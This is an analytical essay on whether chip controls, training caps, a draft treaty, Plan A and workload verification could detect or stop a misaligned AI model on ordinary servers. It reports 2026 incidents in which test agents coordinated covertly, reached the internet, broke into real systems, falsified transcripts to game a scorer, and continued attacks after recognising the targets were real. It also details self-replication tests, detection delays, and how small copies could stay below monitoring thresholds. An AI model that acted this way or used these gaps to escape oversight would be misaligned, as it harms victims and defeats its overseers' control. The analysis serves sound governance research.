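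A rogue AI might not need a million agents, either. Ord notes that a user could apply far more computing than usual, such as 100,000 times as much, to a few important tasks. At his figure of 1,000 tokens for an ordinary answer, that is 100 million tokens per task. A single copy of Large 4 on 14 chips, at the speed assumed above, could complete about a dozen such tasks a day. This works only if the model can split the task into many parallel attempts, and Ord warns that most methods stop improving long before that point unless skilled researchers work on them. However, OpenAI had shown a model using 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model. So inference scaling limits how many tasks a small hidden copy can do at once much more than it limits how much computing the copy can apply to one task.

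Ord made his conclusions conditional on pre-training having stopped producing gains, as reports suggested when he wrote. If developers train ever larger models instead, each copy will need more chips, but the table above shows how much room there is for that. The two trends also blur the line between training and use. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that *inference scaling* sometimes uses as much computing as a small training run, and it calls compute governance as currently practised "a governance of training". The paper finds a growing view among researchers that thresholds on training compute are a useful first filter but cannot be the whole system.

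### Can a model keep itself running without help?

Of the four arrangements, only a copy on rented or hijacked machines might require the model to keep itself running. A model in its developer's service already has chips and staff to maintain them. A person may have opened the account that an agent uses, and the owner of a private server installs the model on purpose. Even on rented or hijacked machines, thieves who steal the weights can do the setup. Evidence about what models can do alone therefore bears only on copies that a model sets up on such machines without human help.

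In 2025 UK AISI introduced RepliBench, a set of 20 groups of tasks that test models for the skills this route requires. To replicate, meaning to set up and maintain a working copy of itself, a model would have to get money and computing power, obtain the weights, install a copy on new machines, and keep it running there. The tasks cover all four areas. The researchers concluded that the five leading models of the time did not pose a credible threat of replicating, although they succeeded at many of the components. The models had trouble passing the identity checks that banks and cloud companies carry out and staying on a machine for long.

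The *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed 11 of the 20 groups over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. A model's chance of replicating in the real world was probably lower than 60%, because the institute tested the components separately, in a closed environment with simulated payment and cloud services. In the real world, a model would have to complete them in sequence without being caught. With four stages and an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The real odds in 2025 were probably worse, because the models did best at the early stages and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. The institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

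The test is more informative when a model fails it. UK AISI reasons that a model that cannot do every component task probably cannot replicate by itself, but does not claim that a model that can do them all could replicate.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reached a similar judgement in the *International AI Safety Report*, writing that researchers had demonstrated persistence, the ability to keep operating despite attempts at shutdown, only in certain laboratory settings. In one such study, a model was told that certain code and weights were its own, and it copied them to a new server when it had the chance. Models still could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, and the gap between these demonstrations and robust persistence "remains large". However, the chart beside that passage shows results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which newer models had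 already overtaken by the time the report came out. The report also says that the length of task an agent can complete unaided had been doubling about every seven months.

Air, Volkov and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) that AI models could copy a working open-weight model onto other computers without human help. Most of the AI models tested succeeded in a minority of attempts, and the best succeeded in 81%, but the targets were deliberately easy and had no defences.

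A model that can replicate may not try to. As of December 2025 the British institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, and in the 2026 study the researchers instructed them to do it. Neither finding covers models released since the summer of 2026, so both may understate what current systems can do. These laboratory tests also cannot show how long a copy would last on machines whose owners were paying attention. Evidence on that has to come from cases in which agents reached real computers outside their limits, several of which occurred in 2026.

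## Who noticed when AI agents exceeded their limits in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, and OpenAI took several more days to find out that its own agents were responsible. This is the best documented of the year's incidents and one of the quickest to come to light. Others took weeks or months, and some victims learned of a break-in only when the AI's developer told them.

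### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test on its own research systems and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. It intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. Most of the activity came from a model OpenAI had built for internal research and never meant to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers in a version with more safeguards.

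According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on 12 May, on an internal server that supplied them all with software. Others found the note and began leaving their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May some agents had used the server to reach the internet, and around then an internal team saw some of this activity.

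On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server to communicate, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server out. After a second alert the next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. Staff rebuilt it, blocked the routes they knew about, and restarted the security tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within a day.

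OpenAI's monitoring had therefore worked at least twice before the attack. Staff had most of the relevant facts, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand how much the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Accounts of the attack give different starting dates because they cover different activity. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in the security writer Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and draws on logs from an outside machine that the agents used as a base. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own systems to 11–13 July, and those are the dates to use for measuring how long detection took. The agents first ran commands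 on those systems on the afternoon of 11 July and had administrator access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours later.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on Thursday 16 July and said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That puts detection between 13 and 15 July, two to four days after the agents got in. The company's automated monitoring, which uses a language model to sort through security records, had connected several suspicious signals. Hugging Face also said it had changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend slowed the company down.

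Hugging Face could tell from thousands of actions spread over many short-lived machines that an autonomous agent system was attacking it, but it could not tell which model was behind the attack. It considered a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and an open-weight model with no restrictions, but it was neither.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert inside OpenAI flagged unusual account activity on its research network. The activity came from agents in later test runs that were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says it played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Staff began shutting the tests down about five and a half hours after the alert.

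The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two during its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' role on 21 July.

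The model responsible was identified nine days after the break-in, by comparing the victim's records with the developer's. This involved some luck, because OpenAI was investigating a different set of agents when it found the link.

Stopping the model took longer still. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that everything using that family of models was off, but they later found another, little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. Although OpenAI owned the weights and controlled the machines, its staff took nine days from making the connection to find every running copy.

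### How far can the public account be trusted?

Much of this timeline relies on OpenAI's own account, but outsiders have checked some of it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another research group. They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

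The three investigators reviewed transcripts of about 1,300 agent runs, including the models' written reasoning. They could not read all of this themselves, so they gave most of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the dates of the internal alerts have no independent confirmation.

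Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, accurately reconstructed thousands of actions from its logs and concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the models' reasoning, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents had been trying to cheat because their tasks were unintentionally impossible.

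The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. The agents looked for ways to falsify them because they mistakenly expected the scorer to read them. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to catch a misaligned model through its developer's records, although plenty of accurate evidence remained in this case.

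The investigators also found that many of the agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't establish. Activity was therefore probably already falling when Hugging Face noticed the attack, and its response may have done little to end it.

OpenAI says a monitoring system it now uses, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans at length. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the case, and staff had also received the alerts in June and early July.

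### Cases that took longer to surface

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records, as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. Staff began on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests, the earliest in April. The review eventually covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents.

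Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. In one incident, four runs attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic stored the transcripts of these runs for up to 16 weeks before anybody searched them for this problem. On 27 July, it told the organisations it could reach. Neither of the two it initially reached had noticed anything.

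An outsider did react quickly to part of one incident. A model had put a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour. By then the package had run on 15 real systems, including a scanner at a security company. The checks flagged the package as malicious, which is routine for PyPI, without identifying an AI agent as its author.

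Some of the models noticed the problem before any person did. In all four runs against the first company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real but continued anyway. In another incident, a newer research model also recognised that its target was real, and it stopped. Anthropic staff learned of both cases only afterwards, from the transcripts. Anthropic says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own and regards the incidents mainly as failures of its testing arrangements. They are therefore weaker examples of rogue AI than the Hugging Face attack, but just as useful for measuring how long unauthorised activity can go unnoticed.

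OpenAI's agents had gone further than its first disclosure suggested. On 18 June they accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents had also used a public website in Germany as a message board, and that OpenAI had known for weeks without announcing it. US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the company on 9 September to complain that the activity was more extensive than it had disclosed.

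According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026), OpenAI had by 26 September notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, and it expected to notify more. Not all of these cases were break-ins, since OpenAI also included websites that the agents had altered or whose service they might have disrupted. One alert victim can still provide only an incomplete picture. Hugging Face's discovery led OpenAI to review its records, which revealed potentially affected organisations that OpenAI had not identified in July.

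Google confirmed in September that its AI had accessed real systems without permission in May. Meta confirmed in August, after a report by the news site The Information, that one of its models had got into another company's systems during a security test and changed something there. Tom's Guide reports that both companies blamed testing environments wrongly left connected to the internet. Irregular was again the tester in Meta's case. Little is public about who first noticed either incident. Google publicly confirmed its incident three to five months after it happened, but its staff may have known much sooner.

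OpenAI reports that two outside testing partners also found incidents, separate from the Hugging Face attack, in which its models reached the internet during tests the partners were running. As the ones running the tests, the partners had reason to read the results.

### An agent that looked for other people's models

In October the security company Symantec described a different kind of agent, which people had built to commit crimes. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains that it was designed to find AI models left open to the internet and use them to plan attacks on further targets. The models' owners would pay for the computing. The agent's operators would stay anonymous and wouldn't have to worry about an AI company closing their account. Their instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without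 asking a human for approval.

Symantec caught it with a decoy, a server set up to look like an unprotected AI service. Over the summer the operators' software connected to the decoy and sent it the agent's complete instructions, which were meant for a working model to carry out. The decoy also logged more than 127,000 other requests, most of them from people or programs searching for open models and trying stolen passwords for AI services.

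There is good evidence of what the operators wanted but poor evidence of what they achieved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) notes that the decoy did not run any of the agent's tools. Symantec's researchers have no evidence that anyone has used the agent in large-scale attacks, according to a Russian news report, iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*. Some coverage, such as TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reads as if the whole plan had already succeeded.

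The agent was also doing what its makers wanted, so this is misuse, not misalignment. It matters here because it would run as the previous section described, on machines whose owners don't know about it. An owner might notice the cost if it were large. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports a case that the security company Mandiant studied, in which a business's accounting agent got stuck in a loop and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour. But an agent that writes steadily all day on a model like Mistral Large 4 costs a few dollars, which its owner could easily overlook.

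### Did any of these cases involve a new site?

| Case | When the agents acted | Where the model ran | Who noticed | How | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on its own network | from 12 May | OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI staff | observation by a team, then security alerts | about 2 weeks; staff grasped its importance after about 10 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI's systems | OpenAI | unclear | at least 6 weeks; 12 until it told the government |
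| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI's research systems | Hugging Face | automated monitoring of its own systems | 2–4 days; 9 to identify the model |
| Anthropic's three incidents | from April | dedicated test systems | Anthropic | review of stored transcripts | up to 16 weeks |
| Package on PyPI (part of one Anthropic incident) | by July | dedicated test systems | PyPI | automatic security checks | about 1 hour |
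| Google | May | a test environment | unclear | unclear | 3–5 months to public confirmation |
| Agent found by Symantec | summer | other people's exposed models, by design | Symantec | decoy server | unknown |

None of these cases involved a new or undeclared data centre. The Hugging Face agents used outside machines as bases and for storage, but these belonged to existing companies and their customers, and the model stayed on OpenAI's systems. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself elsewhere. The agent Symantec found was looking for models that somebody else was already running.

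The agents probably also used little computing power. On the rough assumptions used earlier for Large 4, the 1,200 agents on the message board would need about 25 H100s, which draw about 25 kW. OpenAI's model may be much larger than Large 4, but ten times as many chips would draw about 250 kW, a fortieth of the 10 MW at which satellites begin to find data centres reliably.

In the cases where it is clear who noticed first, it was the victim, the developer, or a security company, never a government agency or compute provider. That may partly reflect who publishes reports, since a cloud company that closed a suspicious account would have little reason to announce it.

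### What would be different for a model outside its developer's control?

Most of these models were under test or in training, and their developers had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that the safeguards on their released products would have caught or blocked the behaviour. If so, the incidents make misbehaviour by released models look harder to detect than it is. But conditions for detection were unusually favourable in other ways, because the developers kept complete records, including the models' reasoning, and had no customer privacy to limit what they read. They could also switch the models off. A developer would have none of these advantages with a stolen copy on rented chips.

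The agents also acted conspicuously. They sent tens of thousands of messages, crashed a server and took thousands of actions against Hugging Face in a few days. A model that made a few careful requests a day would leave monitoring systems much less evidence to connect. The 2026 detection delays are therefore probably closer to the minimum for such a model than to the average, though there are too few cases to be sure.

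The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by the big companies' agents, including escapes from testing and invented results. That total excludes undetected incidents and depends on which developers searched their records and what they chose to share. Anthropic's three incidents had been in its files since as early as April, but a count made on 22 July would have left them out.

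## Can control of training and chips make up for the gap?

Supporters of chip controls can accept that satellites would never pick out a rogue model on ordinary servers and still believe their policy deals with it. Besides finding data centres, they want governments to limit what developers may train, keep a record of where the chips are, and have the power to shut them down. A government with those powers might not need to search for a misaligned model, because nobody would have trained it or it would have nowhere to run.

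### Training as the gate

A developer cannot deploy, leak or lose control of a model that was never trained, so limiting training today also limits what can go wrong on a rented server in five years. Preventing a training run is also efficient, because one run can lead to thousands of copies that a government would otherwise have to find.

Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call computing power crucial for both developing and deploying AI, and a data-centre chip such as the H100 can do either job. A government register of these chips, drawn up to catch secret training, would therefore also list most of the machines that could run a stolen copy of a large model. Besides controlling where chips go, governments could have manufacturers build controls into them, an option the United Nations brief also describes.

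To produce a much stronger successor, a rogue model would have to train one. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, 16 H100s need two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. They would need a thousand years for the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example. To finish in months, the model would need tens of thousands of chips, and their owners would surely notice. Spreading the work over home computers wouldn't help much. Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that one frontier training run would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful run on scattered machines so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

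### A treaty that caps training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* turns the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares call for into a draft treaty. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and either could veto the decisions of its technical body.

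The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must give the technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the computing involved. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing before it starts. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Nobody may put more than 10²³ FLOP of further training into a model that already exists when the treaty takes effect.

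These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the main limit, and the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 500 times the limit. The drafters would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the amount of computing instead.

To enforce the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days after the treaty takes effect, each country must find every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, bring it into a declared site, and submit a register of locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of the chips. Large data centres can stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller groups may have to move their chips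 to a bigger site and use them over the internet, much as cloud customers do now. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would also check what the declared chips are doing. If they can't get enough assurance about how the chips are being used, the operator must switch them off.

### Plan A and its ceiling

Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, would let AI development continue at a controlled pace. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor describes the proposal as a temporary pause in frontier research, whereas Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades.

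In *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure. The whole world then pauses new training, probably by verifying that chips run only inference. After long negotiations, training resumes on condition that the leading companies publish their algorithms and provide access to their models.

Under the chip rules, according to Alexander, chip factories, the companies that buy chips, and the data centres that house them would register with the government and submit to inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, cryptographic software in the chips would let either the American or the Chinese government stop them at any time, and cruder off-switches would be used until that technology is ready. Data centres that train models would also have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove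 that they are running the code they claim to run.

From the early 2030s, the two governments would raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would pause it at about the level of the best human experts and spend roughly ten years using models at that level to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims people intend.

The plan's designers don't assume that the models under the ceiling will be aligned. Alexander says its safety case rests mainly on control, which means keeping the models in guarded data centres where AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do. Outside connections would be so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades. If a model escaped anyway, people would be ready to trade with it instead of treating it purely as an enemy. These controls address misaligned models in use more directly than anything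 in the draft treaty, but they apply to models that are still in the guarded data centres.

The slow connections would be hard to combine with a public service. A site could send out only about 1.7 kilobytes a second if the weights of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 were to take 20 years to leave. At four bytes per token, that is the output of about 20 agents, each writing 20 tokens a second. The limit might suit a closed research site, but a site with thousands of customers would have to send out far more, so it would need some other way to tell weights from ordinary answers.

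### Sixteen chips are enough for one copy

One copy of Large 4 fits on 14 H100s, and the draft treaty monitors only groups with more capacity than 16. The drafters chose that number with training in mind. Sixteen H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach the banned level, so a small unmonitored group is poorly suited to training a forbidden model. Very few private individuals own that many, since sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters expect lower limits to be harder to enforce because they think groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

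None of these reasons concerns running a finished model, and a limit that works well against training is just above the hardware needed to run one copy. The treaty would cover the hardware for a model ten times the size of Large 4. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to come down to eight, but even that might miss a copy of Large 4 running on eight H200s.

Several copies in separate buildings could also each stay under the limit. The treaty counts chips together if they are in the same place, linked by fast connections, or networked to work on one job. Its technical body would have to decide whether a few agents that send each other messages are working on one job.

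A copy on 16 H100s could also modify itself to some extent. At the drafters' assumed speed, it would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training in about ten weeks. Training above 10²² FLOP would require permission, so the copy would be breaking the rules after the first week, but no inspector would be watching those chips. Ten weeks of training wouldn't produce a superintelligence, but it might well be enough to adapt a model to a particular job, which people already do with far less computation.

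### A licensed developer can still make a misaligned model

Inspectors can measure how much computing a training run uses, but they can't measure the aims of the resulting model. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can say with certainty how a model would act in situations that differ from its training. Their treaty avoids this problem by keeping new models weak, which makes sense as long as weak models are harmless. Plan A relies less on keeping models weak, because licensed developers would go on training stronger models up to the ceiling, and one of these could be misaligned even if its developer had followed every rule.

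The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that registering chips would add little protection. The agents that broke in ran on OpenAI's own research systems, which a chip register would have listed correctly. Plan A's off-switch could have stopped them, but only after somebody had noticed the attack and traced it to OpenAI, which took nine days.

Outside assessors do not necessarily do better. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by someone who helped assess misalignment risk at AI companies, explains that the assessors had to decide in advance what argument they wanted to make and then design questions to support it. They could ask about particular worries, such as whether a model could reason in a form people can't read, but they couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The essay says they had no room to discover problems they hadn't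 thought of. The publication rules in Plan A would probably help, because they would reveal how developers trained a model and let researchers elsewhere look for trouble. But some kinds of misalignment might still appear only in situations that no tester had tried.

A model can also become more capable without further training. Scher and colleagues point out that a new way of prompting, or writing instructions for a model, could make an old model do much better on an important test. Their treaty requires the technical body to watch for such discoveries, but its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting because prompting doesn't change the weights. A model that was too weak to worry about when inspectors approved it could therefore become dangerous later, with no new training run for anyone to refuse.

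Control of chips would help more with stopping a rogue model than with noticing one. Under Plan A, a government that knew a misaligned copy was somewhere on registered chips could halt them all without working out which ones held it. This would be a real gain, because even OpenAI was slow to find every running version of its own model, and because somebody hosting a copy could not avoid the halt by moving it to another registered provider. But it would also cut off every hospital, company and government office that relied on those chips, so governments would hesitate to do it on a suspicion. Somebody would also have to decide when to switch everything back on, and the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal has no actual decision procedures.

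### Models that developers have already released

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of their weights were public. Scher and colleagues conclude that it is not feasible to stop people from using these models. They consider it feasible to prevent large modifications, and their limit on further training is meant to do that.

In the post defending the chip rules, Alexander suggests that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models after 2030 may sacrifice little, because developers are unlikely to give away a model that costs $10 billion to train. But he also expects open-weight models to become as capable as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within six to twelve months if trends hold. The US government briefly banned Fable because it feared people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and Anthropic has kept Mythos from the public.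 If he is right, anyone could download models that capable about three years before the ban began, and the ban would not recall them.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, who wants a much stricter policy, thinks that models already in wide use probably won't contribute to a loss of human control, however people combine them, and is content for them to keep running. This is plausible for the models of 2025. Scher and colleagues similarly say only that, as of August 2025, existing models did not "obviously" seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, one of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face was a less restricted version of a product that OpenAI was selling.

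The treaty's drafters concede the main point of the objection. They write that governments need to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. If a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control inference as well as training, which "would require more invasive measures". They also say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Controls on training work for models that have not yet been trained, so their value depends heavily on how early they take effect.

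### Finding the chips while training gets cheaper

Neither proposal can control chips that nobody has found. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a search of only the leading AI developers would probably miss most chips. Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips using sales records and the size of the big sites.

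The missing 1.5% is less worrying for training than for running a model. Plan A's designers worry that a government might use it for a secret project, but according to Alexander, they calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. However, 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's data is about 300,000, and if each had the memory of an H100, they could hold more than 20,000 copies of Large 4. There will be many more chips by the time any deal begins.

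A rogue copy may have no access to hidden chips and may not need them. The treaty gives governments good tools for finding a hidden cluster, including sales records, interviews with technicians and protection for whistleblowers. It also allows surprise inspections, which the host country must agree to within 24 hours. That is too little time to empty a data centre unseen, but someone could easily delete a file.

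Meanwhile, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored H100s could produce it in a week. To keep up, governments would have to cut the minimum size of the chip clusters they monitor by two-thirds every year, starting from a limit that the drafters already expect to be hard to enforce. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of progress at the estimated rate.

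To address this gap, the treaty bans research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into training across scattered sites and into better AI chips. The drafters think the ban is feasible partly because so few people do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff.

Plan A would slow research into algorithms but make companies publish what they find. The same commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement called this inadequate, arguing that somebody will probably discover a method efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Other readers replied that the plan is meant to slow such discoveries, and one said, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. The disagreement matters because nobody knows how long either training gate would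 last. Alexander accepts that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, the deal can't work, because anyone could be hiding a few such computers.

### Which cases each proposal would cover, and when

The table lists the four places where a misaligned model might run. "Covered" means a government would know about the chips and could have them stopped. In every row, somebody would first have to notice that the model was misaligned.

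| Where the model runs | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own machines | Covered by day 120; the ban on large new training runs applies from the first day | Covered, with close watch on the models, from about 2030 |
| Commercial provider | Provider's chips covered by day 120; running existing models stays legal | Provider's chips covered from about 2030 |
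| Copy on rented or hijacked machines | Covered by day 120 if the site has more than 16 H100s' worth of chips | Covered from about 2030 if the chips are among the 98.5% |
| Private hardware | Not covered up to 16 H100s; large modifications illegal but hard to detect | AI chips covered from about 2030 if found; consumer hardware not covered |

The treaty's deadlines are counted in days from when it takes effect, and its drafters say the political will for it does not yet exist. The dates for Plan A are approximate, based on its timetable. In an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox place the president's decision in 2028 or 2029. Building the technology to monitor the data centres would then take a year or two, unless somebody had already built it.

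Some chip tracking has begun. Alexander reports that in January 2026 the US government started requiring chipmakers to identify their customers and their customers' customers, as part of a policy for selling certain chips to China. Buyers must certify that they won't disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the US government. This requirement could give some warning of a new open-weight model, but it doesn't affect models already in circulation.

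Rodriguez and Cox list other steps governments could take before any deal. These include kits that restrict existing chips to inference and a rule that companies use, for example, 80% of their computing to serve customers and 20% for research. Both would slow the arrival of new models, but the second would also leave a company with more capacity for running the models it already has.

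## What could reveal a misaligned model on ordinary servers?

Governments with chip registers and off-switches could stop a misaligned model, but only after somebody had noticed it. Inspectors might notice it by checking what the chips are computing, a compute provider from its customer records, a developer from its own logs, and an outsider from the model's behaviour. Inspectors could get the strongest evidence of which model is running, but much of the equipment they would need has been proposed but not built. Providers and developers already hold useful records, though only about their own customers and models.

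### Recomputing a sample of the work

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes workload verification using devices that engineers could add to existing data centres. The paper is a working draft, published partly to attract corrections, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the drafters of the treaty also work. The design is for an agreement between rival states, in which inspectors from one state check a data centre in the other. The data centre's owner may be cheating and fears that the inspectors will steal its secrets.

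1. Inspectors attach a *network tap*, a device that copies traffic without interrupting it, to the cable connecting a group of chips to the rest of the network. For inference, a group could be a few hundred chips. Customers' questions and the model's answers all travel along that cable.
2. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a *hash*, a short code that changes if the data changes and that nobody can turn back into the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The owner gets a copy of the tap's signal, to check that nothing else is leaving.
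3. The owner stores the traffic itself, with notes on what each stretch of it was.
4. At any later time, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The owner must feed the matching traffic into sealed computers inside the data centre. There are at least three of these, from different suppliers: the owner trusts one, the inspectors another, and a third party the last.
5. Each computer runs the recorded computation again with the model the owner declared, and compares the results. It then checks whether the work was training or inference, whether the model is on an approved list, and whether the output suggests a banned use. A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree.

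An owner who can't produce traffic that matches a hash fails the check outright. If the recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, the owner may have lied about the model or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Cankaya leaves open how the two states would determine which had happened.

Inspectors need to check only a small sample. If a fraction p of the workloads break the rules and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

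P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Making 3,000 checks gives a 95% chance of catching a violation that affects 0.1% of the workloads, however large the data centre is. Suppose a copy of Mistral Large 4 is running on 14 chips in a site with 145,000 chips, as in the earlier training example. If every chip does an equal share, the copy accounts for about 0.01% of the work, and finding it with 95% confidence takes about 31,000 checks. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, so the number of checks would not be the obstacle. These figures assume that checking a violating workload always reveals the violation.

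That assumption is most reasonable for a model that nobody has approved. The sealed computers need the exact weights to reproduce an answer, so someone running a stolen model on rented chips would have to hand over the weights or fail the check. Cankaya's list would also cover the software around each model, so running an approved model in an unapproved agent program would be a violation too.

A model could pass every approval test and still be misaligned. When it serves customers as usual, recomputation only confirms that it is the approved model. A person or another AI would have to examine the outputs and judge them suspicious. Cankaya considers approved models running for banned purposes the hardest violation to defend against.

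A rogue model also differs from the cheating government that Cankaya's design is meant to catch. The owner of the data centre would usually be a victim who wants to find the copy, so inspectors might not need all the safeguards against a dishonest owner. But the design relies partly on deterrence, because a state that gets caught once has a lot to lose. Deterrence may be weaker against a model with many copies, since it might lose only one of them.

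Plan A's data centres would need some way to tell smuggled weights from ordinary answers, and recomputation could help. If the declared model reproduces an answer exactly, that answer has no room for hidden data. Radio signals and power lines could still carry data past the tap, and Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. Sending out the weights of Large 4 at one kilobit a second would take about 270 years. But the output of one agent writing 20 tokens a second would fit within that rate, so a hidden operator could still get some use out of the chips.

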